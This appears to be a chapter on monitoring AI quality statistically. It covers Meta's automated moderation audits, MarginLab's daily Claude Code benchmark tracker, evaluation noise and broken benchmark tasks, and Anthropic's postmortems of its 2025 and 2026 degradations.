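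Relying on user reports works only if Meta acts on them. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said in April 2026 that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content the league's researchers reported. The league chose and judged the posts itself, and Meta's new rules may have allowed some of them. Still, if Instagram's failure rate for ordinary users' reports is close to 93%, those reports can't make up for what the software no longer removes.

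### Replacing the reviewers with language models

Any given system has to trade off the two kinds of mistake, but a more accurate system can reduce both at once. Meta is now trying to achieve this with large language models. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes in full a statement in which Meta says that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers were wrong in 10% of removals, for example, 13% fewer mistakes would lower this to 8.7%.

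Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual content on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. However, it said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Part of the decrease could therefore come from the new way of measuring. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, they may also overlook the same violations in both tasks. (A later section deals with how to combine an automated judge with human checks.)

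Employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. These accounts are consistent with Meta's test results, which are averages. If most of the test posts were in English, the average could still go up when a system improved in English and got worse in Amharic. Separate audits for each language would show whether this happened.

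Averages also give every mistake equal weight. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes this case and a dispute in Brazil, where President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts before the election. Even a large random audit would almost certainly miss such cases, and Meta learned of them from public complaints.

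Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a human would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Such a review is sensible where a mistake does unusual harm. Meta denied favoring either candidate and blamed technical errors, but the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed between the candidates. A stratified audit could have tested this claim. Reviewers who didn't know Meta's original decisions would label a random sample of each campaign's posts, both restricted and unrestricted, and the auditors would then compare the campaigns' rates of wrongful restriction.

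## A daily public benchmark of Claude Code

Meta's reviewers can sample real decisions because the company holds the records. People outside a company can't see its records, but they can buy its product and give it the same test every day. MarginLab, which has no ties to the leading model developers, does this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user describes a task, and Claude Code carries it out by reading and editing the project's files and running commands.

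### How the tracker works

Every day MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In each task, Claude Code has to make a change that someone once made to a real software project. It succeeds if its version passes a set of hidden tests without breaking anything else.

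MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the best Claude model available, according to the tracker's own page, quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. A news report, *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, adds that the tasks run in the ordinary command-line program. The score therefore reflects everything a paying user gets, including the model, Anthropic's servers and the harness (the software that gives the model its instructions and tools). A drop in the pass rate can come from any of these, and the pass rate alone can't show which.

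MarginLab also pools the results by week and by month, and records running time, cost and the number of tool calls. These measures can show when the coding agent needs more steps to solve the same tasks. The project was a response to Anthropic's September 2025 account of faults that had degraded Claude, which the next section covers.

### The January alert

In late January 2026 the tracker showed that the pass rate had fallen by about 4 percentage points over 30 days, from a baseline of 58%. It marked the fall as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a fall this large less than 5% of the time.

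The alert drew hundreds of comments on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in the thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that a fault in the harness had appeared on 26 January and that Anthropic had rolled it back on the 28th. Users asked what the fault was and how much it mattered, but he explained neither in his post.

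A three-day fault can't easily explain a four-point fall in the 30-day average. Three days are a tenth of the period, so the pass rate on those days would have had to drop by 40 points, from 58% to 18%. One commenter noticed that the tracker's graph began only on 8 January, but even with 22 days of data, the rate would have had to drop by 29 points. Either drop would have been obvious on the graph, but another commenter described a small decline that went up and down. If the fault lowered the pass rate by 10 points for three days, it accounts for one point of the four-point fall over 30 days.

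The rest may have come from other changes to Claude Code that month, from the model or the servers, or from chance. MarginLab could narrow this down by running the same tasks on an older, frozen release of Claude Code. If only the newest release did worse, the cause would be in the release. If both did worse, it would more likely be in the model or the servers. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) recommends including such a control in every regression test.

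### How small a fall the tracker can detect

Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, objected in the Hacker News thread that 50 tasks run once a day are too few. He argued that much of the movement in the score could be random. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day and average the scores.

The margin formula from the section on Meta gives a margin of 13.7 points for a pass rate of 58% measured on 50 results. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports a similar limit of 13.8 points for a single day. Its limits for a week and a month are slightly smaller than the formula gives, so MarginLab may calculate them differently.

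| Results | Reported limit | Limit from the formula | Limit if the baseline has equally many results | True fall that such a comparison detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | 13.8 points | 13.7 points | 19.3 points | 28 points |
| 350 (a week) | 4.8 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points | 10.4 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 5.2 points |

The fourth column accounts for another objection from the thread, that MarginLab appeared to treat the baseline as an exact number although it too comes from a limited number of runs. If both periods have the same number of results, the uncertainty of the difference is √2 times what it would be with an exact baseline. A drop of 4 points would then just exceed the four-week limit of 3.7. With only 22 days of data in each period, the limit would be 4.1 points and the drop would be just below it, so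 the January alert was weaker evidence than its label suggested.

The last column is larger because a significance limit is not the same as a fall that the test will reliably find. If the true fall is exactly equal to the limit, random variation will make the measured fall smaller than that about half the time, and no alarm will follow. To plan a test, engineers choose the fall they want to find and calculate how many results they need in each period:

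n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates before and after the change. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses this kind of approximation. For a fall from 58% to 54%, n is about 2,400 results in each period, which would take MarginLab 48 days before the change and another 48 after it. Detecting a fall to 48% takes only about 390 results in each period, or eight days.

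Press's remedy would produce 1,500 to 3,000 results a day and reduce the daily limit to roughly 2 points, but its price is an obstacle. The tracker's developer estimated that running 50 tasks a day through Anthropic's paid interface would cost $100–150 a day, and was using a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same price per task, Press's plan would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Press said that AI developers sometimes give free credits to popular benchmarks, but another commenter worried that Anthropic could then recognize the test's requests and treat them with extra care.

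The two sides also disagreed about what counts as noise. Press gave overloaded servers as an example of a random influence on the score. Others replied that a user whose answers get worse at busy times has a real problem, which a tracker ought to measure. Several runs spread over the day would average out the variation and also show whether it followed a daily pattern.

### Scores that move when nothing has changed

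An operator can measure the noise by running the same test several times on the same system. Arnob gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same 150 math problems ten times on one day, with identical settings. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and they differed by at least 3 points in 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs. An engineer who treated every 3-point drop as a regression would have raised many false alarms.

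Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the range in Arnob's test shrank to 0.67 points, because the result still varied on only one problem across five runs.

Coding agents' scores vary more from run to run, even at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores can vary at temperature zero because servers handle many requests together, and small differences in rounding can change which word the model picks.

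A coding agent builds on each word it writes, so one different word can change the outcome. In one example, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (short pieces of text). One run then planned to "search for" a piece of code, and the other planned to "check" the source. The run that planned to "search for" the code looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other run searched the whole folder and solved the task.

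The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 1.5 points in the median combination. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with this much variation, engineers would need about 9 runs of each system to detect a 2-point difference and 36 runs to detect a 1-point difference. At 500 tasks a run, 36 runs are 18,000 attempts per system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread measured on one benchmark doesn't hold everywhere, so each team has to measure its own.

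### Repeating tasks or drawing new ones

A score depends partly on luck, because some sets of tasks are easier than others and the coding agent's results vary from run to run. If a tester uses the same tasks every day, only the variation between runs can change the score by chance.

Arnob's ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, but it would have been about 3.0 if he had used a fresh set of 150 problems each time. If MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks, as the reports suggest, its daily limit may therefore be too cautious. The median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, scaled from 500 tasks to 50, would put 95% of daily scores within about 9 points of the average, compared with 13.7 under the standard formula.

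A benchmark score can fall because the tasks changed, as a public dispute in April 2026 showed. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% to 68.3% on a benchmark called BridgeBench, whose makers took this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first test had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, so most of the reported fall came from the 24 added tasks. (The 87.6% and the original 83.3% presumably use different scoring, since both describe the same six tasks.)

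However, a month of results on the same 50 tasks gives a precise estimate for those tasks but much less information about programming in general. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs of each pairing on a single coding task. Such a test can measure variation on that task very well, but not how the system performs on others.

The 1,400 results come from 50 tasks, so they aren't 1,400 independent pieces of evidence about programming in general. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to calculate margins of error when results are related in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors, which are used to calculate the margins, are 40–60% too small in typical evaluations. To estimate uncertainty, its own method draws questions at random and keeps all the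 answers to each question together.

More repeats still help when comparing two versions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that answers usually vary more from one attempt to the next than they do because of the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question makes the comparison much more sensitive. Arnob estimated that one run of 150 problems could reliably detect a change of 8.15 points, and that five runs could detect a change of 3.6. An operator with money for 1,500 attempts a day might therefore run 300 tasks five times, as Press suggested. This covers more kinds of work than running 50 tasks 30 times and reduces the noise more than running 300 tasks once.

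### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

Using the same tasks also allows a paired comparison, in which engineers look only at the tasks whose result changed. Suppose the old version of a coding agent passes 174 of 300 tasks (58%) and the new version passes 156 (52%). If engineers treat these results as two separate samples, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance.

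Now suppose the engineers check each task and find that 30 went from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. If the versions were equally good, the 42 changes should split about evenly. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the engineers have good evidence that the new version is worse.

The advantage disappears if most tasks are unstable. If 80 tasks had gone from pass to fail and 62 the other way, the net loss would still be 18 tasks, but that split could easily be due to chance. In one combination that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. More than a third of the tasks could therefore pass or fail with nothing changed. Running each task several times makes its result steadier and restores some of the advantage.

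Arnob reports that a paired test raised no false alarms in the 45 comparisons. This shows that the 3-point rule was poor, but it isn't evidence that pairing was necessary. An unpaired test on 150 problems would also have raised none, because it would have required a difference of about 8 points, and no two runs differed by more than 4.7. Pairing is useful because it can find real changes that an unpaired test would miss.

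### False alarms from looking every day

The 5% risk of a false alarm is for a single test, but MarginLab tests every day. If nothing changes for 30 days and the days are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Half of these false results would be improvements, so the chance of at least one false decline is 53%.

The same thing affects anyone who watches several products. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, describes a daily record for two coding agents. Over 95 days that is 190 chances for a false alarm, and about nine or ten would be expected even if neither product had changed. Brown reports that Claude Code's pass rate was recently 52%, against a baseline of 65%, and that this was significant. If each day had 50 tasks, the limit would be 13.2 points, and a single day at 52% would fall just short of it. Brown also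 advises readers not to trust one bad day, and reports that the slide had lasted about a week, which would be much stronger evidence. (He sells a service for switching between models, so he has a reason to emphasize such slides.)

A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 daily tests, each is held to 0.17%, which raises MarginLab's daily limit from about 14 points to 22. *evalci* offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method applies the full division only to the most extreme result and relaxes it step by step for the others. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits an operator who can investigate a few false ones. A later section explains tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results.

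Pooling the results over 30 days can still produce false alarms. Each day's 30-day average shares 29 of its days with the previous one, so a false alarm can last for a week or more and look as if new data keep confirming it. Repeating the 50 tasks after every significant daily fall would be a better check. If MarginLab raised an alarm only when the second run also showed a significant fall, chance would cause a false alarm about once in 1,600 days. But MarginLab would also miss more real falls, because each would have to show up in both runs.

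### A "Nominal" reading in April

MarginLab later switched its tracker to Claude Opus 4.6. In a Hacker News thread from 6 April 2026, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, the user StanAngeloff described a noticeable decline in Claude's work and said the tracker read "Nominal". Many others in the thread reported similar problems, though some had noticed no change. Anthropic has since confirmed that Claude Code had three faults that spring.

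"Nominal" meant only that the tracker had found no significant fall. If the true pass rate had dropped by 3 points, a week of results would have had about a one-in-five chance of setting off an alarm. The faults may also have done the most harm in long sessions where the user made many corrections, and a benchmark of separate tasks doesn't reproduce such sessions.

To show that a product has *not* got worse, testers need a different kind of test. They first decide how large a fall they could tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method, called an equivalence test, with the bounds fixed in advance. If MarginLab measured the same pass rate in two successive four-week periods, it could rule out a fall of more than about 3.7 points, but not one of 2 points.

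### Broken tasks

All of these calculations assume that a pass means the coding agent did the task properly and a failure means it didn't. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) found that this often isn't true of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but now estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and has withdrawn the recommendation.

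An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task in its original software project, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 were broken (34.1%). The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

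| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the instructions don't mention | Correct solutions fail |
| The instructions leave out a requirement | Correct solutions fail |
| The instructions contradict the tests | Correct solutions fail |
| The tests check too little | Incomplete solutions pass |

In one task, an example line in the instructions began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a coding agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

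Faults like this make the tracker less sensitive, though they don't necessarily cause false alarms, because a task that always fails will fail today as it did yesterday. Suppose 15 of MarginLab's 50 tasks are impossible. A pass rate of 58% then means that Claude Code solves 29 of the 35 valid tasks, or 83%. If its success on the valid tasks fell by 10 points, the overall score would fall by only 7, and MarginLab would need about twice as many results to detect the drop. Tests that check too little reduce sensitivity even more, since a coding agent could start to leave work unfinished and keep its score.

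The figure of 15 tasks is an assumption. MarginLab selected its own subset, which it describes as resistant to contamination (models having seen the solutions during training), and may have left out many of the broken tasks. MarginLab could check by comparing its subset with OpenAI's list of broken tasks, if OpenAI shared it.

The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 27.4% of tasks were impossible, no model could score above 72.6%, so the best model must be passing some of them. Weak tests probably explain part of this. A model might also guess an unstated requirement or reproduce the original solution from its training data. A score that depends on memorized solutions could stay high even if the product became worse at new work.

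Replacing the broken tasks would interrupt the record, so MarginLab could run the old and new task sets side by side for a few weeks and then start a new baseline, as it already has to do for each new model.

### Cheaper ways to notice a silent change

Many developers build on a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests, and can't see whether the provider has changed something. Arnob quotes Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't change the weights (a model's learned numbers) under an existing model name. The same page warns that the systems around the model, such as safety classifiers and the software that routes requests, can change.

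Running a full benchmark often enough to catch such changes is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a far cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the model a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over many requests and check whether the average has shifted by more than the normal variation.

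In tests on 290 slightly altered models, this method detected changes about as well as a set of 100 algebra questions. Checking one model hourly for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 with the algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 API connections from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's own API, and Anthropic was not among the providers.

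The monitoring adds up to 42.8 years across all the connections, or about 375,000 hourly checks, so a 5% rule would produce almost 19,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore counted a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and also met a minimum size. They asked some of the providers about the changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so all 37 suspected changes remain unconfirmed.

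Only 23% of the connections that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that links to many providers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. The method looks for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which one appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of its kind. However, the tied prompts differ from model to model, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that testers may have to search for new ones after each change. That paper's method uses one fixed set of prompts for every model.

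These methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the answers got better or worse. An alarm would be a good reason to run a larger set of coding tasks, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for their method. The methods would also have missed the fault of 26 January, because it was in Claude Code's harness and the probes go directly to the model. Claude Code's releases have version numbers, so MarginLab could look for that kind of fault by running each new release and the previous one on the same tasks.

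## Anthropic's two investigations of complaints about Claude

MarginLab has to judge Claude Code mainly from its pass rate. Anthropic also has the source code, the server logs and its users' complaints, and it has published two postmortems, or engineering accounts of what went wrong. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Both times, users noticed that Claude had got worse before Anthropic's own evaluations showed it.

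### Three faults in August 2025

Complaints about Claude began in early August 2025. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work across servers sent many more requests to them, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

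Another fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug was harder to find. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, drops the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. On Google's TPUs, several chips share this calculation and must identify the same token as most likely. They sometimes worked at different levels of numerical precision, got different results and dropped the most likely token, which could be "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

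Anthropic had added a workaround for the precision problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers corrected the problem and removed the workaround, without knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. Under some conditions, this bug made a fast method of finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

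| Fault | Began | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

### Why a fault in a few requests is hard to see

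Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they failed 30 percentage points more often than usual, the average pass rate would have fallen by 0.24 points (0.008 × 30) when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, and by 4.8 points when 16% did.

If Claude normally passes 60% of the items on a test, the sample-size formula from the section on the public benchmark gives about 650,000 items per run to detect the smaller fall and about 1,660 to detect the larger one, with 5% significance and 80% power. The number of items needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so when the affected share grows 20 times, the test can be about 400 times smaller. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, which is too few to detect either fall at that power.

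Complaint totals are diluted in the same way. The invented assistant from earlier sections gives 100,000 answers a week and receives 680 thumbs-downs. A fault like this one in 0.8% of its answers would add 240 wrong answers but only about 11 thumbs-downs, too few to stand out when the weekly total can easily vary by 50 by chance. If the fault affected 16% of answers all week, it would add 4,800 wrong answers and about 216 thumbs-downs, a rise of almost a third. Anthropic saw a similar pattern. Complaints were ambiguous for most of August and spiked on the 29th, the day of the change that misrouted more requests.

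Engineers can avoid the dilution by comparing groups of servers instead of averaging across them. The pass rate on the wrong servers would be 30%, and about 40 test items per group would be enough to detect the difference. Sorting complaints by server would also help. In the invented example, the 800 answers from the wrong servers would get about 16 thumbs-downs in a week instead of the expected five. An operator who checks many groups every day needs stricter limits to avoid false alarms, but a fall of 30 points would still stand out.

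Individual users could notice a fault that didn't show in the averages. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong servers, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In fact, follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the one before, so users who had one message misrouted tended to have later ones misrouted too. Over the whole episode, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. But the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so many developers who used Claude there could truthfully report no problems.

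### Why Anthropic was slow to find the faults

Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the system, and gave the change to a small "canary" group first. It now says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error will usually see the program fail and correct the error, so it may still pass the test. The user waits longer and pays for the extra tokens, but the pass rate stays the same. Running time or the number of attempts could have been a better signal of that kind of fault.

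Anthropic's privacy rules made the complaints harder to investigate. The rules limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault.

Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When reports spiked on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's routing change, which looked routine. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates, and together they looked random. An operator could make this easier by recording the model, software version and server group with every complaint and checking which of these the complaints share.

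Anthropic announced one problem while the wider investigation was going on. The quality of Opus 4.1 was lower for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, according to a status notice that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. This gives a company a reason to doubt such complaints even when they are right.

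Anthropic promised evaluations that could more reliably tell a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A test on separate servers could not detect a routing fault, however many items it had, because its requests would never reach the wrong servers. Anthropic also promised engineers better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and a new check for unexpected characters in the output.

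### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code had already broken in January 2026 because of the harness fault, which was unrelated to the servers. In March and April, Anthropic made three more damaging changes to the product.

| Change | Live | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
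| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, had the same problems, but the API did not. So an engineer who tested the model through the API, without Claude Code's settings and instructions, would have found nothing wrong.

### The lower default effort

Effort is a setting that controls how much work Claude does on a request, including how long it thinks, how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before returning to the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Anthropic set the default to high in February, but Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. On 4 March the company changed the default to medium.

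Anthropic had tested this change in its internal evaluations, where medium effort did slightly worse and was much faster on most tasks. But a small average loss can include a large loss on difficult work. If medium effort lowered the pass rate by 15 points on the hardest tenth of tasks and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 1.5 points, but a developer who worked mostly on those hard tasks would see a drop close to 15 points.

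Easy tests may show no loss from lower effort. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model three times each at low, medium and high effort on a coding task with eight planted faults, and did the same with a set of ten mathematical problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and only the time differed. This is a tiny experiment on one person's blog, but it illustrates why a test set can't measure the benefit of extra effort if the model can solve every item at low effort.

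Anthropic announced the change in a dialog inside the program and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. One developer wrote on Hacker News that he hadn't known about the change until the quality of Claude's work collapsed, and that he lost about a day as a result. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and chose an even higher default for Opus 4.7. It had known about the trade-off from the start, but changed its mind after seeing evidence of how much users minded.

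### The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each change. Anthropic also caches the processed conversation for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long break the cache is empty, and the system has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which a user returns after an hour to a 900,000-token conversation and the next message uses up a significant part of that user's allowance.

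On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by having Claude Code delete the older reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting older reasoning on every later turn. Claude went on working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

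The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions resumed after an hour's break, and few tests pause for an hour. Resuming old sessions was normal use for some people, although Anthropic calls it a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

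Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the engineers looking for it. One changed how Anthropic's servers queue messages, but only for its own staff. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who installed the public version to check a complaint could still find nothing wrong. If customers also had the display change, it would have protected many of them, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions had the bug. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

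Engineers could look for such a bug more directly than with a benchmark score. They could make a test session appear to be an hour old, send several messages and check that Claude's recent reasoning is still in each request. This check gives the same result every time, so it needs no statistics. A sudden rise in cache misses could also have pointed to the fault, although cache misses don't measure answer quality.

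Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is therefore giving the reviewer access to more code. The test covered one known bug, and the engineers knew where to look, so it doesn't show how many unknown bugs the reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise. The reviewer's accuracy has since become more important. By July 2026, a version of Claude that works in Slack was submitting 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026).

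### The word limits and a 3% drop

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no decline, and released it with the model on 16 April.

During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each. They also used a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the word limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line containing those limits on 20 April.

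Ablation requires many test results when the effects are small. On a test with a 60% pass rate, engineers need about 4,200 results from each version to reliably detect a 3-point fall. If they test 20 harmless lines at the usual 5% level, they should expect about one false positive. Ablation can also miss harmful lines that duplicate each other. If the prompt contains two instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic reports that the word limits caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so engineers would sometimes also have to remove lines in pairs.

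The 3% drop is not very strong evidence on its own, since Anthropic gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many evaluations it ran. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes it less likely to be due to chance. Removing the line also took little effort, and the worst result would have been longer messages, so Anthropic was right not to wait for stronger evidence.

### What the 2025 remedies covered

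By spring 2026 Anthropic had promised to test its production systems continuously, but customers again had to tell it that something was wrong. The earlier remedies mostly concerned the servers, and they may have helped there, because Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems behind it were working properly. The new faults were in the product between the user and the API.

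Continuous tests of Claude Code itself could have measured the lower effort, but Anthropic already knew that medium effort scored slightly worse. The tests would have missed the reasoning bug unless a session included a long break. Anthropic tested the word limits for several weeks before release, but its evaluations were too narrow to show the damage. MarginLab's tracker ran the real product and still read "Nominal" on 6 April, when both the lower effort and the reasoning bug were live, which suggests that running the real product isn't enough. A test has to resemble the way people use the product, which for Claude Code includes long sessions, interruptions and corrections.

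The second postmortem lists more specific remedies. More Anthropic staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Engineers will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the ablations, and make sure an instruction written for one model applies only to that model. Any change that could make Claude less capable will also go through a broader set of tests, a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

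These measures fit the faults of that spring fairly well, but using the public version would not have been enough to catch the reasoning bug, because the display change hid it there too. Neither postmortem sets a target, such as the smallest drop that Anthropic's tests should detect, that customers could use to judge whether the remedies work.

### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, the company gives a change to a small share of users and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a fault but makes the fault harder to see in the overall figures. If 5% of users get a version that fails 3 percentage points more often, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.15 points. To see the full 3-point difference, the company has to compare those users with the others over the same days.

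The word limits would have been a good candidate for a split test. Anthropic added them to the prompt on the day it released Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed a change in quality couldn't tell whether the model or the prompt had caused it. If Anthropic had given half of the Opus 4.7 users the old prompt, the two groups would have differed only in the prompt.

Real sessions have no hidden tests to show whether the work is right, so the company needs other measures, such as bug reports, repeated instructions and how often users interrupt Claude. These measures are all ambiguous, and a small group may produce too few reports to show anything. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025, and they didn't reveal the three faults. The waiting period also has to be long enough for the fault to appear, because a ten-minute trial would never have triggered a bug that occurred only after an hour's break.

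### Evidence from users' own sessions

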